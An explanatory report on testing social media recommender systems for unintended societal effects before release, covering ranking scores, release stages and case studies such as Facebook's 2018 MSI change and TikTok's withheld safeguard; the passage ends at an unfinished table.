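# Testing recommender systems for unintended societal effects before release

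## How recommender systems work and how a change reaches users

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user of an online service. The items can be posts, videos, news stories, products, job advertisements or other people's accounts. On social media, the most familiar result is the feed, the scrolling list of posts a user sees on opening the app, but a platform usually runs separate recommenders for its feed, sidebars, suggested accounts and advertising. A single platform changes these systems dozens or hundreds of times a year, according to *Better Feeds*, a report by a working group of academics and industry veterans (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025).

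Most changes to a recommender system have a commercial or technical aim, such as increasing the time people spend in the app. They can also unintentionally alter how people feel, what they believe, whom they trust or how they earn a living. Testing a change before release means looking for these effects while few people or none have the new version. Judging such a test requires knowing how the system assembles a feed and how a change gets from engineers to users.

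### How a feed comes together

Moehring and colleagues divide the work into four stages. First, the platform removes items that break its rules. A fast, rough procedure then picks out candidates, the items that might interest the user, from a pool that can contain billions. Next, a slower model gives each candidate a ranking score and sorts the candidates by it. Finally, in re-ranking, the software adjusts the order for other purposes, such as keeping the feed from becoming repetitive. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process for LinkedIn's feed, which typically scores 512 candidate posts per request and has a few hundred milliseconds to do so.

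Recommender systems score candidates by predicting engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. For every candidate, machine-learning models estimate the probability that the user will take each action. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), reduces the logic to how similar users engaged with similar posts. The predictions are less accurate than the reputation of these systems suggests. Narayanan estimated that users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. In his view, recommenders are powerful in the aggregate, because they can identify the posts that will catch on with large numbers of people.

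The recommender then has to turn several predictions into one order. In the standard design the ranking score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is a weight that sets how much that action counts. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta, gives this as the basic form of the score on Instagram's feed. The models learn the probabilities from data, but the company sets the weights and can change them without building a new model.

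Suppose a feed counts only likes and comments, and a like has a weight of 1. The two candidates are a friend's holiday photo and a quarrelsome post about a local tax. The viewer is less likely to like the tax post than the photo, but more likely to comment on it.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment weighs 2 | Score if a comment weighs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
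| Tax post | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10 | 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19 |

The photo ranks first at a comment weight of 2 and the tax post ranks first at 5, although the posts and the viewer are the same. The order flips at 3, where the photo's lead on likes (0.06) equals its deficit on comments (0.02) multiplied by the weight. Someone at the company raised the weight on comments, perhaps hoping for more conversation between friends, and this promoted quarrels about tax without anyone deciding to do so.

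The same change affects people differently. If a viewer comments half as often, the chances of a comment fall to 0.005 and 0.015, so the photo still leads at a weight of 5 and the order flips only at 6. Such habits strongly influence predictions in real systems. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 (where 1 would mean identical order) between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's own past rate of liking, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer rather than the post.

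Some platforms have a neural network produce the score directly, as Moehring and colleagues describe. The company assigns a value to each kind of past action, and the network learns to predict the value of showing an item. The company's judgement about how much each action matters is then in the training data, where it is harder to see than in a formula.

### The feedback loop

A change of weights is hard to assess because viewers, authors and models do not stay as they were. Recommendations shape behaviour, and that behaviour trains later recommendations, in a cycle called the feedback loop. In the example, more people now see the tax post and some of them comment. Their comments enter the training data, and the models learn to predict comments on similar posts. LinkedIn updates its ranking models every day with new interactions, as Hertel and colleagues report, so the loop there can repeat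 daily.

Creators also respond to changes in a recommender. Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, cite interviews and simulations on this response, including creators' reports that they put what they believe the algorithm favours ahead of their own creative intentions. A local politician who notices that argumentative posts spread further may write more of them, which also changes the pool of posts available to recommend.

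Small changes can have large effects by the time they reach users. Narayanan ran a simple simulation of a post spreading through a network while the platform lowered the chance that a user would see it. A 10% reduction made almost no difference, while a 20% reduction cut the post's reach tenfold. He attaches no importance to the exact figures, which come from a stylised network, but they illustrate that reach need not change in proportion to a post's score. His *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies the point to paying subscribers, whose tweets had their scores multiplied by between two and four. The gain in reach could have been smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet, and the company could have measured it only by running a live experiment.

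X, formerly Twitter, released the source code of its main feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Such code shows how software computes a score, but not how people will respond to the resulting feed. Changes also interfere with one another. Instagram tunes its weights jointly, so adding a term to the sum shifts the effect of every other term. A company can even be surprised by the direction of an effect. Facebook's 2018 ranking change had the stated goal of favouring friends and family but, by Narayanan's account, gave divisive posts more reach.

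### The stages of release

A change usually goes through offline evaluation, sometimes simulation, then an internal trial, an A/B test, a staged rollout and a holdout, in that order. Companies' routines differ, and they may skip steps.

**Offline evaluation** tests a recommender on recorded data, which takes few resources and exposes no users to its output. Engineers check, for example, whether a new model would have predicted last week's likes better than the old one did. They can also use off-policy evaluation, a refinement that estimates from the logs how a different ranking would have performed. The main weakness of offline evaluation is that the logs contain reactions only to what the old system showed. LinkedIn's engineers built a ranker on a large language model that looked promising offline but never outperformed the existing system with live users. It worked well for posts from strangers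 but poorly for posts from people's own networks, because the strength of a relationship is hard to express in a text prompt. Chen and colleagues use offline measures only to screen ideas. They argue that replaying old data cannot measure the effect of adding a new term to the score, since the effect depends on the other terms and on how users respond.

**Simulation** uses assumed user reactions where real ones are missing. A simulator is a program in which artificial users respond to a recommender over many rounds, so engineers can watch a feedback loop run without exposing real people to it. The results can be no better than the assumptions about how users behave. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes an artificial version of X with 50,000 users in which only the scoring rule varies. Buhayh and colleagues note that researchers outside the companies use simulators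 partly because they lack the large user base that a live test needs. Many researchers now use language-model agents, which are simulated users whose actions a large language model generates from a profile and a memory. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on such agents in recommendation and found that the share of papers using them as stand-ins for users rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025.

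In an **internal trial**, employees use the new version on their own accounts. They can spot broken pages and obviously bad recommendations before outside users see them. But employees are too few, and too unlike the public, for the trial to reveal effects on political attitudes or teenagers' sleep.

The **A/B test**, a live experiment, is the first stage to involve the public. It assigns users at random to the old version (the control group) or the new version (the treatment group) and compares outcomes. With enough users, random assignment makes the two groups alike in age, politics, temperament and everything else, including traits that nobody measured. If their outcomes later differ by more than chance would produce, the change is the cause. Comparing people who chose the new version with people who declined it would not support this conclusion, because they may have differed from the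 start.

A test on a small share of users can detect very small differences. When Chen and colleagues re-tested six terms of Instagram's score, they gave each version to 3% of traffic and ran each experiment for twelve to seventeen days. This was enough to distinguish a difference of about 0.02% in the number of sessions, or visits to the app, from chance. However, the six experiments produced 270 comparisons, and at the usual 95% standard about fourteen would have been flagged by chance alone, so the team based its verdicts on a few measures fixed for each term. Companies also set guardrail metrics, which are measures that must not worsen beyond a set limit if a change is to launch. An A/B test can measure anything the company records or asks about in surveys. Many such tests last only days or weeks, according to Moehring and colleagues, which is too short to detect effects that build up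 slowly. On a very large platform, even a test on a small percentage of users can expose millions of people.

If the results satisfy the company, it begins a **staged rollout**, releasing the new version to a growing share of users and pausing to check for problems. Rare failures emerge at this stage, as do the first effects that appear only when many people have the change at once. On Instagram, engineers can add a new term to the score through a configuration change, which they can ship in hours and withdraw just as quickly. Withdrawing it does not undo harm it has already done, such as damage to a friendship or a business.

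A **holdout** is a group of users whom the company keeps on the old version after launching a change to everyone else, so that it can measure long-run effects. Narayanan cites a Facebook experiment in which more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, which a two-week test would have missed. One of the Instagram terms launched after showing a repeated gain of 0.066% in sessions, but eight weeks later Chen and colleagues measured a contribution of 0.009%, too small to distinguish from zero. They attributed the drop to the retuning of other weights in the meantime. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run holdouts for at least twelve months and publish the results. They also warn that if a company stops retraining the models that serve the holdout group, the old version will look worse than it was.

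### Four levels of effect

An unintended societal effect is a change in users' welfare, beliefs or relationships, or in public life, that the designers did not intend. It may be good or bad, and it can occur at four levels. The stages of release differ in how well they detect effects at each level.

Effects on individual users include lost sleep, compulsive use, lower mood, or a feed they would not have chosen. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm selected for them. Researchers often state the size of such effects in standard deviations (SDs), which measure how much an outcome typically varies among people. When an outcome follows a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. For example, if people rate their well-being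 from 0 to 10 with an SD of 2, and the treatment group ends up 0.1 points below the control group, the effect is −0.05 SD. That would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. The person might never notice, but an effect of this size could still matter across a hundred million users.

An average can hide opposite or unequal effects on groups of users. LinkedIn's new ranking model raised time spent by 2.10% overall, but by 2.38% among daily users, 0.82% among monthly users and not measurably among new ones. Similarly, a change that doesn't harm the average adult may harm minors or people with an eating disorder. A test will detect this only if the company analyzes the group separately and includes enough of its members.

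Creators and publishers depend on recommenders for their audience and often for their income. One Instagram ranking term left the number of sessions flat but shifted attention towards photos, carousels (posts with several images) and shorter content. This probably hurt makers of long videos, since places near the top of a feed are limited. An A/B test that randomises viewers does not measure creators' gains and losses unless someone calculates them separately.

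Effects on public life reach people who never open the app. They include changes in the tone of political debate, trust in science or journalism, and the conduct of elections. Moehring and colleagues describe harms at this level as widespread, hard to reverse and produced by feedback loops between the recommender and other parties, such as users and institutions. Narayanan argues that experiments on users cannot measure these effects, even in theory, because they assume that each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. If a change coarsens political debate, the control group lives with the same coarser debate, so the comparison shows no difference. His argument holds for trials that randomise individuals, but it is weaker for trials that randomise whole towns or networks of friends, which keep more of the spillovers (the effects of one user's treatment on another) within the same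 group.

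## Past releases whose effects were not foreseen

Facebook's 2018 ranking change is the best-documented case of a recommender system affecting public life in ways its makers did not intend. The company's researchers studied the effects after launch, and a former employee later disclosed their memos. Evidence on other releases is thinner. Some of it comes from whistleblowers and some from allegations in an ongoing lawsuit.

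### Facebook's 2018 News Feed change

On January 11, 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would prioritize posts from friends, family and groups. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between people and improve their well-being. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with others, and he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article about the company's internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

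The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Each response to a post earned points, and the recommender arranged the feed to encourage as many points as possible. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a 2021 CNN article, gives nearly the same values as Hagey and Horwitz:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
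| RSVP to an event | 15 (Metz) or 30 (Hagey and Horwitz) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people were connected only by belonging to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

With these weights, the tax post in the earlier example would score 0.94 and the holiday photo 0.40, if every comment was significant and all the people were equally close. A comment weight just above 3 had been enough to put the tax post first. The scale also ignored tone, so a five-word insult earned as many points as a five-word compliment, and even a stranger's insult earned 9.

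Facebook built the scale in just over a month. Its researchers surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of its largest markets about the kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many put little value on reshares of their posts, which they saw as exchanges between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Data scientists also examined experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, to predict how much each kind of feedback would encourage people to post. The weights therefore partly reflected what would keep people posting rather than what they found meaningful. A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook also ran three live tests of the new scale, at various strengths, on a subset of users.

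Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a non-profit research organisation, noted that the internal document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, thought such a change needed "thousands of different ways of testing it" because it rewired the whole network. He added that in some countries, such as Myanmar, people used Facebook more for news than for friendships.

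Facebook anticipated part of the problem. Three days after the announcement, Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, conceded on Twitter that the risks included "more uncivil conversations" and less informative stories (the fact-checking site StopFake reproduced his posts). He expected more good than harm because most interactions happened on friends' posts, which were a problem much less often than posts from pages (the accounts of businesses, publishers and public figures). Facebook also knew that pages tailored their posts to its algorithm, and it had recently begun to act against "engagement bait", such as posts that ask everyone with a certain star sign to click "like".

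By the company's usual measures, the change worked. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018 it slowed the decline in comments and generally increased the number of daily users. Total time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, although according to an internal note from 2019 the change increased the time people spent looking at the News Feed. The gains were uneven and did not last. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it had chosen 11 countries in which to combine MSI with more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

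In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, within months of the launch, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had dropped. Between the second half of 2017 and the first half of 2018, the data firm Comscore recorded declines in visitors of 12% for ABC News, 13% for BuzzFeed and 46% for Breitbart. Facebook had warned publishers to expect losses, but it had not planned for them to change the content they produced.

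That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, told a senior Facebook official by email that the new ranking rewarded divisive material and put his staff under pressure to produce it. He cited a BuzzFeed list about things white people tend to say. Readers shared it 13,000 times and left 16,000 comments, many of which were arguments about race. Items on animals and self-care drew few readers. BuzzFeed relied on Facebook for traffic, so Peretti had a commercial interest in changing the algorithm, but Facebook's researchers were finding similar patterns in their own data.

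### The internal research and the proposed fixes

A November 2018 Facebook memo on whether the platform rewarded outrage reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed to other popular sites. This correlation does not show that the comments caused the clicks, since a provocative headline could produce both, or that the pattern began with MSI. The memo mainly argued that some publishers would notice that negativity drew clicks and produce more of it, to their audience's detriment.

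In other memos, researchers reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts, and concluded that weighting reshares heavily was giving angry people more reach.

Political parties said they had adapted too. In an April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers described what party staff in several European countries had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and that they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. According to Metz, several parties told Facebook that the change had altered the nature of politics for the worse. Hagey and Horwitz report that some parties said they had shifted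 their policy positions to do better on the platform.

These accounts describe the feedback loop, but the Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for tactics they would have used anyway. Data from outside the parties also leave it unclear whether the algorithm was responsible. Constella Intelligence, a risk-protection firm, found that insults and threats on Spanish public Facebook pages about social and political issues increased by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. The clashes could explain much of that increase. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry...* (2019) describes data from NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media. In early 2019, engagement with news was about 50% higher than in 2018, and "angry" was the most common reaction to political stories. Nieman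 Lab cautioned that the same stories might have risen without the algorithm.

The clearest evidence on cause comes from attempts to fix the system. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Later the team focused on "downstream MSI", a component that gave a reshared post credit for the comments and reshares expected from people further down the chain, in addition to the user's own likely response. A post likely to spread could therefore rise in a user's feed even if that user had little interest in it.

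Early tests showed that reducing this component for civic and health information also reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020, and was already making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed going further. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but doubted that the company could apply it broadly, and said "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In effect, Facebook was using meaningful social interactions (MSI) as a guardrail metric, so it could reject a fix for problems MSI had caused because the fix lowered MSI.

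Facebook later made some changes. In September 2020 it announced internally that the "angry" emoji, which it had already cut from 5 points to 1.5, would be worth 0 points. The decision was partly about public relations. A planning document from July records a discussion with communications staff about whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that for sensitive topics such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

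Most of this is public because lawyers for Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress. A consortium of 17 news organisations obtained redacted copies. The documents show what employees found and argued at the time, but are not a complete record of the company's research.

Facebook has defended its 2018 ranking change. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company added that, according to research, meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for well-being than the alternative. A spokeswoman also told Metz that MSI was no "sea change",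 because the earlier ranking already took likes, comments and shares into account.

Stone's point about the long-term trend does not rebut the narrower claim in the memos that one set of weights had made an existing problem worse. Brandon Silverman, whose monitoring tool CrowdTangle was bought by Facebook in 2016, made this argument to the BBC, saying critics claimed only that the company contributed to polarisation, probably in ways it could avoid. The spokeswoman's point is harder to dismiss, because if the older ranking also rewarded comments and shares, some of the incentive to provoke people existed before 2018. There is not enough public evidence comparing the two periods to determine how much MSI added.

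### The six-country trial of 2017

A few months before the MSI launch, Facebook tried a more drastic way to give friends' posts more room. On October 19, 2017, it split the feed in two for users in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka. The main feed kept advertisements and posts from friends. Posts from pages, including those of news outlets, charities and political parties, moved to a separate section called Explore. Nieman Lab reported that month that a page could return to the main feed by buying an advertisement.

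Facebook had been testing earlier versions of Explore since the spring, but those were meant to suggest pages that users did not yet follow. The six-country trial was the first test of the split feed, and the trial itself caused harm. Filip Struhárik, an editor at the Slovak newspaper Denník N, reported that organic reach (the number of people who see a post without the publisher paying for it) fell by two thirds for several major Slovak news sites in the first days (The Slovak Spectator, 2017). In Cambodia, the trial sharply reduced visits and engagement for pages, according to Global Voices' *Facebook's ‘Explore Feed’ Experiment Is Hurting Small Businesses, NGOs, and Political Groups* (2017).

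The timing made matters worse in Cambodia, where the government was cracking down on independent media and non-governmental organisations. Some of these groups lost up to 60% of their traffic, according to Quartz's *Facebook's power to undermine democracy is getting stronger*. In Serbia, the journalist Stevan Dojcinovic wrote in the New York Times about the effect on his independent news outlet, which relied on Facebook.

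Facebook ended the trial in March 2018. In a company post, *Ending the Explore Feed Test*, Mosseri (2018) wrote that people surveyed were less satisfied with the posts they saw, and that the split had not helped them connect more with friends and family. He also acknowledged feedback that the trial had made important information harder to reach and that Facebook had communicated the trial poorly. The company said it would change how it decided where to test new products.

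The extent of the damage is less certain than the fall in reach, because readers can find a news site in other ways. According to Struhárik's later figures, in Pixel Envy's *On the Receiving End of Being De-Prioritized in Facebook's News Feed*, Denník N had 3% fewer readers in November 2017 than a year earlier, and nearly 6% fewer in December. Facebook's share of its traffic fell from around 40% to less than 30%. If the share was 40% a year earlier, the number of readers coming from Facebook fell by about 30%, and readers from other sources made up for about half of that loss. Some sites, mostly smaller ones, lost much more, by tens of percentage points. Struhárik also noted that Google was overtaking Facebook as a source of readers everywhere, so the trial may not account for the whole decline.

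The change almost certainly caused the fall in reach, since it removed page posts from the main feed and the drop followed at once. Its political effects are less certain. Critics in Cambodia and Serbia had good reason to worry about independent journalism, but the published figures measure only traffic, not what the public stopped learning or whether anyone's political views changed.

### Instagram Reels

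In 2020, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, added a feed of short videos called Reels to Instagram to compete with TikTok. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, told the BBC for its 2026 documentary *Inside the Rage Machine* that the company had launched Reels without sufficient safeguards. The BBC's report does not describe any test before the launch. Meta was able to run large experiments, and Motyl himself tested feed rankings on as many as hundreds of millions of people at a time, often without their knowledge.

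An internal paper that Motyl gave to the BBC compares comments on Reels with comments on Instagram's main feed. Comments that bullied or harassed someone were 75% more common on Reels. The rate of hate speech was 19% higher there, and the rate of violent or inciting comments was 7% higher. Motyl said that safety staff needed the Reels teams' agreement to introduce a protective feature, and that those teams had reason to refuse because toxic material got more engagement. Another former senior employee said that Meta had hired 700 people to expand Reels while refusing requests for two child-protection specialists and ten election-integrity staff.

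Meta rejects these accounts. It denies deliberately amplifying harmful content for financial gain and says it has invested heavily in safety. The percentages in the internal paper's comparison are relative, so without the underlying rates they do not show how often a typical viewer saw such comments. People may also comment differently on a stranger's video than on a friend's photo, whatever the recommender does. The paper supports the claim that Reels had a worse problem, but it does not show how much of the problem came from ranking rather than from the format or the audience.

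### TikTok's withheld safeguard

In 2021, TikTok changed its recommender to stop users from repeatedly seeing videos on harmful subjects, but kept about 10% of US users, roughly 15 million people, on the old version. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company wanted to know whether the safer feed would reduce "stickiness", a measure of how strongly an app holds its users. The test was designed like an ordinary holdout, except that the control group went without a protection for up to a year.

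One member of the group was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in the last two weeks of his life. About 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggle but did not break the platform's rules, and almost 10% broke them. TikTok wrote in the review that the safeguard had not applied to him "by design", according to *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Stanciuc and Reddick, 2026).

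These details come from a 14-page document that TikTok wrote in March 2023, which was still under court seal when Bloomberg reported on it in August 2026. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, then added the experiment to an existing child-safety lawsuit. She alleges in her amended complaint that such tests gave some users an experience that TikTok had made "less safe by design" (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*). TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some users may keep the original version during a test, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them.

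The lawsuit also describes "ghost" experiments. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports the claim that thousands of users who chose tools such as "Algo Refresh", which is supposed to reset recommendations, received versions that did nothing. A placebo group can help researchers tell whether a tool works or only reassures people. But if the allegation is true, users who were trying to get away from unwanted videos, some of them children, believed they had done so.

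The internal review is strong evidence that Nasca did not have the safeguard and saw a great deal of distressing material. It does not establish what he would have seen with the safeguard, or that its absence caused his death. Comparing the harmful videos shown to the two groups could reveal how the safeguard changed what users in general saw, but according to the published reports, TikTok set out to measure engagement.

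In a separate complaint, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts quotes TikTok's head of child safety policy as saying that the company should consider what its very effective algorithm might displace in children's lives, including sleep, eating and looking people in the eye. The quote shows that a senior employee had thought about such effects, but not that anyone measured them before a release.

### Why testing failed

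A single release can have several unintended effects, and testing can miss each for a different reason. The evidence that the release caused each effect also varies.

| Effect | Why testing failed | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook rewards hostile comments (2018) | Not measured | Strong for the scoring rule; only a correlation for behaviour |
| False posts spread through chains of reshares (2018) | Measured, then overridden for most topics | Internal tests for civic and health posts |
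| Parties and publishers turn negative (2018) | Appeared only at full scale | Alleged by the parties and publishers |
| MSI stops increasing sessions (by 2019) | Appeared late | Internal analysis |
| Publishers lose reach in six countries (2017) | Not measured before the trial | Shown for reach; alleged for public debate |
| Hostile comments are more common on Reels | Unclear; a whistleblower alleges that growth overrode safety | Comparison without random assignment |
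| Harmful videos reach users without TikTok's safeguard (2021) | Risk known, protection withheld | Shown for one user's feed; alleged for his death |

Facebook's launch tests could not have flagged hostility as a problem, because arguments in the comments raised the meaningful social interactions (MSI) score and so made the new version look better. Organisational habits can also keep engineers from noticing harm. Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommender, told the BBC that engineers saw each video as just an ID number and relied on other teams to remove harmful ones.

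Better testing methods would not have changed the outcome in cases where a company measured an effect and overrode the result. Facebook's researchers had already identified downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions) as a cause of false content spreading. The company still had to decide how much engagement it would give up to reduce that spread.

Even an accurate A/B test has difficulty detecting effects that appear only at full scale. Suppose 3% of a party's followers are in a test, and the new ranking doubles the reach of attack posts among them. The total reach of such a post rises by only 3%, which the party's staff would probably not notice. After launch, the reach doubles among all followers, and the party has a strong reason to attack more often. The Explore trial avoided this problem by changing the feed for whole countries, but that also exposed publishers there to the full harm.

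Tests need to run longer to catch effects that appear late. Facebook could have used a holdout group to see that MSI's benefits were fading, but this would have been less useful for detecting the shift in political tone, which would have reached the holdout group too. Some effects also take time to appear within a single person's feed. Ding said that as TikTok updated its algorithm almost weekly, he began to see more borderline videos that came up only after someone had been browsing for a while. A test that checked only the first few recommendations would have missed them.

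## Choosing which effects to test for and how to measure them

A test detects only the effects that someone has decided to measure. Most societal effects have no ready-made measure, so testers have to construct one from a vague worry, such as "this may make people angrier".

### From a worry to a number

Suppose the owners of the feed in the earlier example want to raise the weight on comments from 2 to 5. The tester first names the people the change might harm, who could be all users, those who already argue about politics, or the local councillors who receive the abuse.

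The tester then works out how the change could harm them. Here, the higher weight would promote posts that provoke replies, so users would see more hostile posts, and some would become angrier with their political opponents. The tester can measure each of these steps. Counting hostile posts in the new feed takes hours and needs no live users, whereas a lasting change in attitudes might take months to appear.

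The company next defines the construct, the exact quality that is expected to change. "Anger" could mean the anger that authors express, the anger that readers feel after one post, or a settled dislike of the other party. The measure is the procedure for assigning a number to the construct, such as asking a random sample of users how they felt when they left the app. Finally, the company sets a threshold before it has any results. For example, it might decide to cancel the launch unless it can rule out a rise of more than half a percentage point in the share of users who leave angry.

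Moehring and colleagues suggest combining measures, because a single measure is often ambiguous. Heavy use at night could mean lost sleep or a night shift, so they would pair usage records with survey questions about sleep, regret and unwanted use.

### What each measure costs and how it misleads

| Measure | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Comments per user | Almost none, since the platform already records it |
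| User surveys | "Was this video worth your time?" | Interruptions for users, many of whom do not answer |
| Exposure to harmful items | Harmful posts seen per user per day | Human labelling, or a classifier that works in every language |
| Repetition of one theme | Share of a user's last 100 videos on dieting | Theme labels for every item and a history of each user's feed |
| Reach among creators | Share of views going to the top 1% | Separate analysis, since ordinary tests compare viewers |
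| Attitude scales | Warmth towards a political party | Thousands of respondents over weeks or months |

Engagement is ambiguous because a comment can be a thank-you or an insult. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the values that 715 US users of X said they held with the values expressed in their feeds (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, 2026). Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the algorithm tended to promote values that they ranked lower (−0.15). People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies hardly did (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). Code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so arguing with a post could bring more posts of the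 same kind. The evidence on replies is thin, however, because they made up only 6.8% of the 961 recorded actions, or about 65 replies.

Heavy use can also make an action look more valuable than it is. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a study of Pinterest users, searched for actions that predict a return to the app. Several, including clicks on Pins, predicted more return visits before the researchers accounted for how many items each person had seen, but fewer once they did.

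Surveys can reach people who rarely click or comment, but the answers depend on how the questions are worded. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 experts, including staff from seven large platforms. Several participants had found that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make others angry. On five-point scales, it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5. People who answer may also differ from those who do not. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, corrected for this by giving more weight to under-represented ages, regions and levels of use. This weighting cannot correct for differences the company does not record, such as whether someone was too upset to answer.

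Long questionnaires lose respondents, so testers often shorten them. The team behind POPROX, a live news recommender for research, takes one question from each established scale, according to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025). They also found almost no published research on how long a change takes to affect users' experience.

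Counts of harmful items depend on accurate labels, and a classifier may miss harassment that is recognisable only from the history between two people. Counts also treat every item as equally bad, so they can't show a change in severity. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Instagram found in 2020 that recent changes had made the bullying that users reported less severe but no less common.

Items that are harmless on their own can do harm when a feed repeats them, so repetition is worth measuring. One diet video is fine for most people, but a feed full of them may hurt someone with an eating disorder. Most of the sad or troubling videos in Chase Nasca's TikTok feed broke no rule, so a count of violations would have missed most of them. A repetition score would be just as high for a football fan who only wants football videos, so testers must decide which themes to count.

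The share of views going to the top 1% of creators shows how concentrated attention is, but not which creators receive it. It could stay the same even if meme pages took the audience of every local newspaper. Testers can detect such shifts by tracking the share of views going to specific groups, such as local news outlets or new creators.

Attitude scales come closest to the original concern. On the feeling thermometer, for example, people rate how warmly they feel towards a party. But effects on such scales are small. Cunningham and colleagues put the typical effect of ranking changes on well-being or polarization below 0.05 SD after one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD at the usual 95% confidence level, a tester needs about 6,300 respondents in each group, and for 0.01 SD about 157,000.

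In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being between users with the meaningful social interactions (MSI) ranking and a holdout group that had gone six months without it. If the groups were equal in size, the survey could have detected an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the change did not give the average user the gain in well-being that Zuckerberg had hoped for.

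### What users engage with and what they want

Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), is an audit of Twitter's ranking in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the emotions of the tweet's author and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the author's hostility and how the tweet made them feel about each political side.

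| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological (SD) |
|---|---|
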